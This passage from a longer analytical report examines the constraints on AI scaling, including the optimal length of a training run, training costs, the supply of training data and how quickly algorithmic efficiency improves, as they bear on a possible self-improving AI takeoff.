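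Only one of the three sources of growth, the speed of each chip, depends on better chips. Longer runs need no new hardware, but runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely.

### The longest run worth starting

Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts a run commits to the methods and chips available at the time. A competitor who starts later has less time to train but better methods and chips, and can finish on the same date with a better model.

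A simple formula shows where the balance lies. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts L years before it. The amount of computing is proportional to L. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, starting L years early makes each hour of computing less useful by a factor of e^(−gL). The effective compute of the run is then

effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

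which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year and that the computing a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. Uncertainty about the two rates gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

If the trend so far continues, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. Otherwise, growth would fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold, and training compute would increase about 580-fold over five years instead of 3,125-fold. Developers can ease the limit on hardware by adding new chips during a run, but changing the methods partway through is harder.

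The same formula applies to a takeoff. If AI researchers sped up progress in methods to 10-fold a year, the best length for a training run would fall to 4.6 months, and at 100-fold a year to 2.4 months. Even if methods stopped improving and only chips did, it would be 3.3 years. While hardware kept improving, no developer would have reason to start a 36-year run on a self-improving system's original chips, which is the case assumed in the objection from rising cost. On a fixed stock of chips, however, shorter runs would give each successor less physical compute, and better methods would have to make up the difference.

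### What a single run costs

In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the cost of training 45 frontier models. They multiplied the chip-hours of each final run by the depreciated price of the hardware, added 23% for networking, and then added the cost of energy. They found that the cost of a run grew 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 3.5-fold a year. Over five years, the cost would grow 80-fold at the first rate and 525-fold at the second.

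The newer rate of cost growth fits better with compute growing 5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 to 1.49 times as much computing each year, so 5-fold growth in compute would raise costs 3.4- to 3.7-fold. The older rate would fit compute growth of only 3.2- to 3.6-fold.

The most detailed estimate for a single run is for Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million to train. Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways and got the same result. One assumes the chips were rented at about $2 an hour, and the other adds the cost of electricity to the share of the chips' purchase value that the run used up. Both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement does not confirm that number, which Epoch AI derived largely from vague public statements by xAI. The true number may have been higher, because 246 million chip-hours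 and the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP together imply that each chip sustained about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is over half its theoretical peak and somewhat above the normal range for large runs.

The run took about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 31 average wind turbines produce in a year. The electricity cost $25 million to $62 million at Epoch AI's assumed prices. The chips and the equipment around them were by far the largest expense.

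Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a total cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, but nobody outside OpenAI can narrow the range much.

If the cost of the largest training run had kept growing 3.5-fold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about $2.6 billion by November 2026. The leading companies can pay that. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run as expensive as Grok 4's would cost about 5% of that quarter's spending.

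### The pause of 2024 and 2025

Training compute has grown more slowly among the best models than among the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold growth per year, they would have used about 56 times as much as GPT-4. The largest runs produced models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, but smaller models often performed as well or better.

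GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-numbered version of GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. If compute grows 5-fold a year, a 100-fold increase takes almost three years, so a GPT-5 with 100 times the compute of GPT-4 would not have been due until early 2026.

One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 for a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run could have used around half of its chips for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve users and test new methods. The other reason was that reinforcement learning had become a cheaper way to improve a model than more pretraining.

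Larger pretraining runs still improved models as much as expected, but developers had found cheaper improvements elsewhere. Some commentators took the pause as a sign that larger runs had stopped working. GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, and in You's view, OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested whether pretraining had stopped working, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. They ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and used similar methods, so the differences in their scores came mostly from compute. A curve fitted to these scores predicted how much a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute should improve, and GPT-4.5 did at least that well. If GPT-4.5 really used only three times as much, it did even better for its compute.

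Epoch AI expected the pause to end, because companies were building large data centres and reinforcement learning was quickly becoming expensive too. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. But You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. The evidence from xAI since then is mixed. The company was training models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters by April 2026. But IT之家 reported in July that Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters and that its planned successor would have 2 trillion. Both are smaller than the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which had about 3 trillion.

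The pause weakens the first step of the objection from rising cost, that each generation needs several times more training compute than the last. For more than two years, the best models improved greatly with final training runs not much larger than GPT-4's, but total demand for compute kept rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's combined spending on research and training compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, the year it released a flagship model with a smaller final run.

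## Training data: what is needed and what is left

Larger training runs have usually meant more text. Epoch AI finds that the training sets of language models have grown 3.7-fold a year.

| Model | Released | Training set (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 370 billion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4.9 trillion (estimate) |
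| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion |

These figures are for the amount of text a developer collected, which can differ from the amount used in training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only about 300 billion of the 370 billion tokens it had collected, while other developers train on the same text several times.

Training sets grew about 3,300-fold in the six years from GPT-2 to Qwen3, or 3.7-fold a year, but the published figures have hardly risen since. The largest version of DeepSeek's 2026 model V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Had growth continued at the earlier rate, the largest published training set would have reached about 290 trillion tokens by December 2026. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025, but that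 figure may well be wrong because it is more than six times the one Epoch AI gives for a smaller version released on the same day. Training sets whose size developers do not disclose may also have kept growing.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the supply of public text written by people. They did it in four steps:

1. Google's search index holds about 250 billion web pages.
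2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these gives some 440 trillion tokens. With the uncertainty in each number included, the median is 510 trillion and the 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
3. Much of this is too poor to use. Earlier filtering experiments suggested that developers could train on 10 to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of quality.
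4. Developers can repeat text. The team assumed that this stretches the supply by up to a factor of five.

The last two steps roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues forecast when a single training run would use all the available data by averaging two projections of demand. One extended the past growth of training sets, which they measured at 2.4-fold a year. The other estimated training set size from expected compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The median date was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

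The date depends heavily on that ratio of 20. If a developer uses r tokens per parameter, the rule C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/r, and the compute needed to get through 300 trillion tokens is:

| Tokens per parameter | Compute at which the text runs out (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20 (lowest loss for the compute) | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 150 (the example run with 100 billion parameters) | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,640 (median for mixture-of-experts models) | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |

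The last figure is below the estimate for Grok 4. A developer short of text can move back toward 20 tokens per parameter by training a larger model, but that model costs more to run.

The group behind this forecast has revised it before. In 2022 the group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens as good enough. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and papers, and that repeating data does little harm at first.

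By the end of 2026, the largest reliable published training sets come to about a ninth of the estimated stock. But the amount left depends on how strictly a developer filters the data. One widely used filter keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, far less than a frontier run now uses. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says the team loosened its web filters for this reason. The team had about 27 trillion unique tokens and trained on more than 30 trillion.

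New writing won't add much training data, since the amount of web text grows only about 3% a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing full time could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

After reaching the limit, developers could still make progress by training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that compute could grow up to another hundredfold this way before the gains level off. The loss formula's term for limited data would already be small by then. With the newer constants, 300 trillion tokens reduce it to about 0.01, a seventh of its value for Chinchilla.

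### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to stretch the supply of training text is to repeat it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in experiments that the benefit shrinks after about four passes over the same text.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to get more out of 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text made the models memorise it and get worse at predicting new text. The team got better results by pulling every parameter toward zero up to 30 times as strongly as usual, which limits memorising, and by averaging the predictions of several models trained separately. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss from combining these changes. Running many models for every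 prediction takes a lot of compute, but a single model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with a model of 1.8 billion parameters and only 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of the model after every two passes, trained most new copies partly to imitate the one before, and then combined the copies. After 960 passes in total, the result was as good as ordinary training on 12.9 times as much text. The extra passes take a lot of compute, since the team had to process 96 billion tokens to avoid finding about 1.2 billion new ones.

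Both experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the text used in a frontier run, so it is uncertain how much of the saving would remain at full scale. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that their saving would. Even then, it would only postpone the problem. If data use grows 3.7-fold a year, a 5.17-fold saving offsets 15 months of growth and a 12.9-fold saving about two years.

Studies disagree on whether to repeat a small amount of good text or use all the available text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German language models, found that models did better with many passes over strictly filtered text than with fresh, unfiltered text, even well beyond four passes.

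In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found instead that filtering hurt performance when they used enough compute. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. A model with 15 million parameters never did as well on the raw sample as on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the raw sample. These larger models even benefited from extra pages with the words in random order, presumably because such pages still show which words occur together.

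The two findings are compatible, because filtering saves compute and raw text works better only when compute is plentiful. The compute needed for raw text to win grows with the amount of text. With a model of 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook text from a standard filter after one pass over 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and estimate that filtering would stop being useful at around 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, the largest runs will reach that level in about 2030. An AI improving itself on a fixed stock of chips would never reach it, so it would have to keep filtering.

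### Synthetic text and other media

Models can also write training text. The models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) were trained on up to 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion were synthetic. The team did not check most of the mathematical answers or run the code. It reasoned that a model learns from predicting every token in a document, so a solution with a wrong answer still contains many useful tokens. Lack of variety was a bigger problem, because generated text tends to repeat a few patterns.

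*K2-Horizon* also reports that mathematical text and question-and-answer examples help small models quickly but then stop helping, while web text becomes more valuable as models grow. This suggests human writing is hardest to replace in the largest models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) likewise treats synthetic code examples as a supplement to real programs.

In some experiments, models trained repeatedly on their own output lost the rarer features of human writing, and their text became more and more uniform. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing in human text reduced the damage. Developers already treat synthetic text they generate deliberately differently from synthetic text they collect by accident. The DeepSeek team, for example, removed automatically generated pages from its web data.

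Generating synthetic text takes a lot of compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens, which is more than a fifth of the compute for the 13-day example run. Transformer has reported guesses that AI companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

Even if all the images and video on the web were as useful for a language model as good text, they would cover only 17 months of growth at 3.7-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues count an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens, which gives 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video (about 1.4 million years of footage). Private messages and closed social media might hold another 2,000 trillion tokens, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy, and competing companies control them.

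### Environments and what they cost

For reinforcement learning, developers build environments, simulated workplaces where a model can repeatedly try a graded task. A good environment can provide as much practice as the developer has compute to run, but only in the skill it was designed to teach.

Each training environment takes skilled labour to build. The startup Mechanize says that one engineer spends a week on an environment that fixes a single weakness seen in a frontier model (Reed, 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*). Expert demonstrations also take skilled labour. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build example financial models. At that wage, a 40-hour engineer-week costs $6,000, so 10,000 environments would cost $60 million, about an eighth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

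A frontier company can afford that, and total spending is already much higher. The publication Transformer estimates that the companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on compute. Mercor, which hires out experts, had annual revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026, although part of that came from other customers and from less specialised work.

Skilled people are harder to find than money. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. He told Transformer that the work depends on the few people who are very good at such attacks, and that anyone who builds environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

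### Davidson's case that data would not stop a takeoff

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress speeds up through better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays the same. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, argued in September 2026 that data shortages would slow such an explosion and could delay its start considerably, but would not prevent it. AI companies have plenty of code to train on, but few records of how good researchers decide which experiment to run next.

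Once the explosion is under way, he does not expect the amount of data to matter much. Better methods produce the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. Fixed hardware also limits how much text a developer can use. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with Grok 4's compute would use about 41 trillion tokens, a seventh of the estimated stock.

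Data quality worries Davidson more. Developers have improved it mainly by throwing out bad text and paying experts, which brings it closer to the best human work. To go beyond that level, an AI would have to create better examples itself, which could mean thinking for a long time about each one. Davidson thinks an AI could do this, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. He expects each improvement to take more resources than the last, though perhaps not many more, since the data in many fields is already close to the best human level and progress in those fields may not have slowed.

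He calls the next problem the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, answers and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such body of material will exist for it. A few papers by the inventor would not be enough for models that learn as inefficiently as today's. The AI could therefore become worse at research just after a breakthrough, until it had generated many examples or found a better way to learn.

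Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each slows every step by about the same factor. For example, if going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would have taken four months, and going from there to superintelligence one month, the extra difficulties might lengthen those steps to six months and one and a half months. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

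The argument depends on that slowdown factor staying roughly constant. If each step takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, and the slowdown grows by a factor h with each step, progress accelerates only while q × h is less than 1. In Davidson's example q is a quarter, so the slowdown would have to grow fourfold per step to stop the acceleration. If each step were only a fifth shorter than the last, growth of 25% per step would be enough. Nobody has measured the slowdown factor, which could grow if each new method were further from anything people had written about, or shrink as AI got better at learning from few examples.

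A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter makes a related objection. Good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, and acquiring it may require learning from few examples. If so, progress might not accelerate until AI can already learn about as efficiently as people do.

The last part of Davidson's argument is about how AI would learn other jobs. An AI that has only improved itself in a data centre won't know how to do most of them. He expects that by then it will learn much more efficiently, needing only about as much experience as a person does to pick up a job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such data, but he expects competition to wear down their resistance, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within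 a year.

### The "Goodhart singularity"

Reed does not believe that automated AI research would quickly lead to an AI that is superhuman at everything. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. A system that improves itself inside a data centre can only aim at tests, so its scores would go up, but its ability to do real work might not.

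For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but hardly any records of someone doing the work step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help, because there would still be almost nothing to learn from.

Reed thinks simulation does not solve the problem either. A model that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is realistic. Automatic grading is unreliable even for software. Reed points out that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known coding test. Some information also doesn't exist yet, such as what customers will pay for, which depends on choices they have not made. An AI company would have to put its models to work across the economy, or build its own businesses, to find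 out.

This argument is strong for business, politics and war, but weaker for AI research itself. Reed treats coding as an exception, because a program is already text and AI companies can learn from their own use of the tools. Davidson similarly argues that the companies do research every day and can see where their models fail. An AI could therefore become far better at designing its successors while remaining mediocre at running a business.

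Even so, Transformer reports that parts of research would be hard to learn this way, including running huge computing clusters and choosing between research programmes. Much of what experts know about these tasks has never been written down.

Davidson replies that an efficient way of learning carries over to new fields even when a trained model does not. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one algorithm to master both chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. But chess and Go have exact rules, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Most jobs have neither advantage. The transformer is a better example, although it still needed large amounts of data in each new medium.

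### What human learning proves

People learn from far less data than language models do, so human-level data efficiency must be possible. Davidson estimates that language models use roughly 100,000 to 1 million times as many tokens as people do. Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed.

Some of this difference depends on what counts as training data. The teenager has already spent 16 years looking at the world, which comes to about 10 billion tokens at 30 tokens per second of sight and 16 waking hours a day. Qwen3's training set was still 3,600 times larger, but this is a much smaller gap than a factor of 100,000 or a million. The conversion is crude and leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain.

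The human example proves that better learning is possible, but not how to achieve it or how long that would take. The best measured savings, 5.17-fold and 12.9-fold, amount to only about one order of magnitude, and both used extra compute, which would be scarce in a takeoff on fixed hardware. Davidson says it is unclear how much more efficient language models have become at learning from data. He is also counting on other routes, such as models that learn during a task from what they have just read, or an entirely new approach.

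Even a quick new employee can't learn a job without access to it. Davidson and Reed agree that an AI would likewise have to collect data from real workplaces, and differ mainly on how long this would take. Davidson thinks a few months of recordings could be enough for many jobs. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work, and expects the first attempt to train on the recordings to fail. Such delays across many fields could add several years to a takeoff.

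## Efficiency gains: the falling compute needed for a given result

Better data, model designs and training settings can all reduce the training compute needed for a given result. If these savings are large enough, and continue even when the number of chips stays the same, a self-improving AI could train better successors without waiting for new hardware. Most researchers who have measured the savings think they are large, but the numbers are very uncertain. The error ranges collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

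### Comparing an old recipe with a new one

A training recipe is everything that goes into a run apart from the amount of compute: the design of the model, the data and the settings. To measure an efficiency gain, researchers train models with an old recipe and a new one, each at several amounts of compute, and compare how much compute each needs for the same result. If the old recipe needs C and the new one needs C′, the gain is

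f(C) = C / C′

For example, if the old recipe needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* writes the gain as a function of C because the gain can differ between small and large runs.

The gain also depends on what the researchers keep fixed. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) tests a design that adds about 25% to the training compute per token. An ordinary model of the same size needed 1.38 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, but only 1.10 times as much compute, because each token took less. When the ordinary model could also be larger, it did about as well for the same compute.

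Few people can afford to repeat frontier runs with old recipes. Most estimates therefore come from statistics on models that developers had already trained.

### A halving every eight months

The best-known estimate is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard samples of Wikipedia and newspaper text. Then they took the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted and let better methods stretch each parameter and each token a little further every year:

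L = E + A / (N × eⁿᵗ)ᵃ + B / (D × eᵈᵗ)ᵇ

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and of data. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d on top of any growth in physical compute. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time.

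Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a saving of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it accounted for slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally, because no pair of models in their data showed a saving of even 10,000-fold.

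Training runs also grew larger as methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The formula assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Newer estimates

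A second group that included Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, tried to get around the shortage of long-running tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

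capability = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b stands for the quality of the methods. The value of k averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on k, though. Using k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using k from the Llama 3.1 models alone gives 20.

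Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separated improvements shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 7.5-fold over the period, or about 3.5-fold a year measured from the middle of the first group of releases to the middle of the last. Companies differed far more. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th.

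The highest estimates measure how quickly developers can match a capability level that others have already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached each level with the least training compute so far. Such lines rest on few models and can give absurd results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would imply that the compute needed falls 244 million-fold a year.

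Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. An AI building a successor better than every existing model would have no better model to imitate, so catch-up rates would overstate its progress.

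Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate based on the prices of openly available models, because how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run a model, not to train it.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly saving | Range |
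|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | about 3.5-fold | not given |
| Prices of open models, used by Tadepalli | Running a model, science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Matching an existing level, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | not given |

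Some informal guesses are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the figure at about 4-fold a year in 2025. Ho's own best guess in February 2026, including post-training, was 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. For pretraining, 3-fold a year is a reasonable, fairly cautious figure, and the full rate for frontier models may well be higher.

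### Better data or better models

Ho doubted his own best guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain per year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should have been about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. One possible explanation is that most of the gain came from data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had argued this from experience, without detailed evidence. The 2024 statistics could not settle the question because they do not distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

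In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. Each recipe combined the publicly known improvements of its time. They then trained models on different pairings of recipe and dataset, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, public datasets such as UltraFineWeb drew on the whole web, and their makers had trained software to select the text most likely to improve a model.

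Patel and Han measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and repeated runs to reduce the noise. Comparing losses would not have worked, because a model's loss on any text depends on how closely that text resembles its training data.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. If the savings multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better data account for about two thirds of the total.

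Patel and Han, whose largest runs used a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's training compute, doubt that the same split holds for frontier models. One reason is that small models, which have little capacity, benefit more from carefully filtered text than large ones do, as Mohri and colleagues also found. Frontier developers also train on up to 100 times as many tokens as would give the lowest loss for the compute, so strict filtering could force them to repeat the remaining text dozens of times.

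The 3.7-fold figure probably also understates the value of research on models. Patel and Han think the main purpose of that research was to make large runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and communication between chips can become too slow. A method that solves one of these problems may save no compute in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, because the problem doesn't occur at that scale.

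*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites some evidence from larger runs, in which Li and colleagues compared datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Their own new dataset cut the compute needed tenfold, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Data therefore still mattered at a thousand times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs, though perhaps less than in those smaller runs.

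Which kind of improvement dominates matters for a takeoff. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could make progress on data largely by trial, training on one selection of text after another and measuring the results. But selection can improve a fixed collection of text only so far. Further gains would need new material, much of it synthetic, and the experiment did not test how well that works.

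### Savings that grow with the size of the run

The other explanation for the very high measured rates is that some methods save far more in large runs than in small ones. Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the two in small runs, with models of up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

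The gap widens because the two scaling laws have different slopes. The transformer's reducible loss fell with the 0.093 power of compute and the LSTM's with the 0.067 power. For the same loss, the two have to satisfy

constant × (C′)^(−0.093) = constant × C^(−0.067)

so C′ grows in proportion to C^0.72, and the saving C / C′ in proportion to C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the advantage of the transformer, without anyone inventing anything.

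Most later changes behaved differently. When the researchers removed improvements such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order from a modern transformer, the slope hardly changed, and most of these improvements had cut compute less than twofold. The savings also overlapped. In small runs, all the tested changes since the LSTM, including the transformer itself, together cut compute 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7-fold.

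Extending the fitted curves to a typical large run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives this breakdown:

| Change since 2012 | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by the 2020 scaling advice | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two savings grow with compute, and they make up 88% of the total saving on a logarithmic scale. In a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be only about 20-fold. From 2012 to 2023, that is a saving of 1.3-fold a year for someone who kept making runs that small, compared with 2.1-fold a year for someone whose runs grew with the field.

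As a result, the measured rate of progress can depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the recipe. Their efficiency appears to improve 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

The breakdown relies on extrapolating from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs more than 10,000 times as large. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap.

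Other evidence suggests that savings that grow with compute matter even more than the breakdown implies. The breakdown counts mixture of experts as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. The saving is 7-fold for runs of 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

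Forethought also used an earlier version of the same extrapolation to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It found that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that gain came from the transformer, so efficiency would have improved very little in most years.

Growing savings can't explain all of the improvement in models, however. Ho points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

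A self-improving AI on a frontier company's chips would keep all the savings already available at that scale and lose only the additional savings from still larger runs. Forethought notes that this could make progress on fixed hardware slower or faster than past trends suggest. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, but frontier-sized runs may benefit from methods that would have looked useless in any earlier run. Finding those methods could require large experiments.

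### Keeping the same pace on fixed hardware

While the training compute of the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, efficiency has grown 2- to 6-fold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With an efficiency gain of 3-fold, effective compute grows

5 × 3 = 15-fold a year

Now suppose the stock of chips stops growing and the length of each run stays the same. For effective compute to keep growing 15-fold a year, efficiency alone has to improve 15-fold. That does not mean research has to go five times as fast, because efficiency gains multiply. The right comparison is between logarithms:

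ln 15 / ln 3 = 2.71 / 1.10 ≈ 2.5

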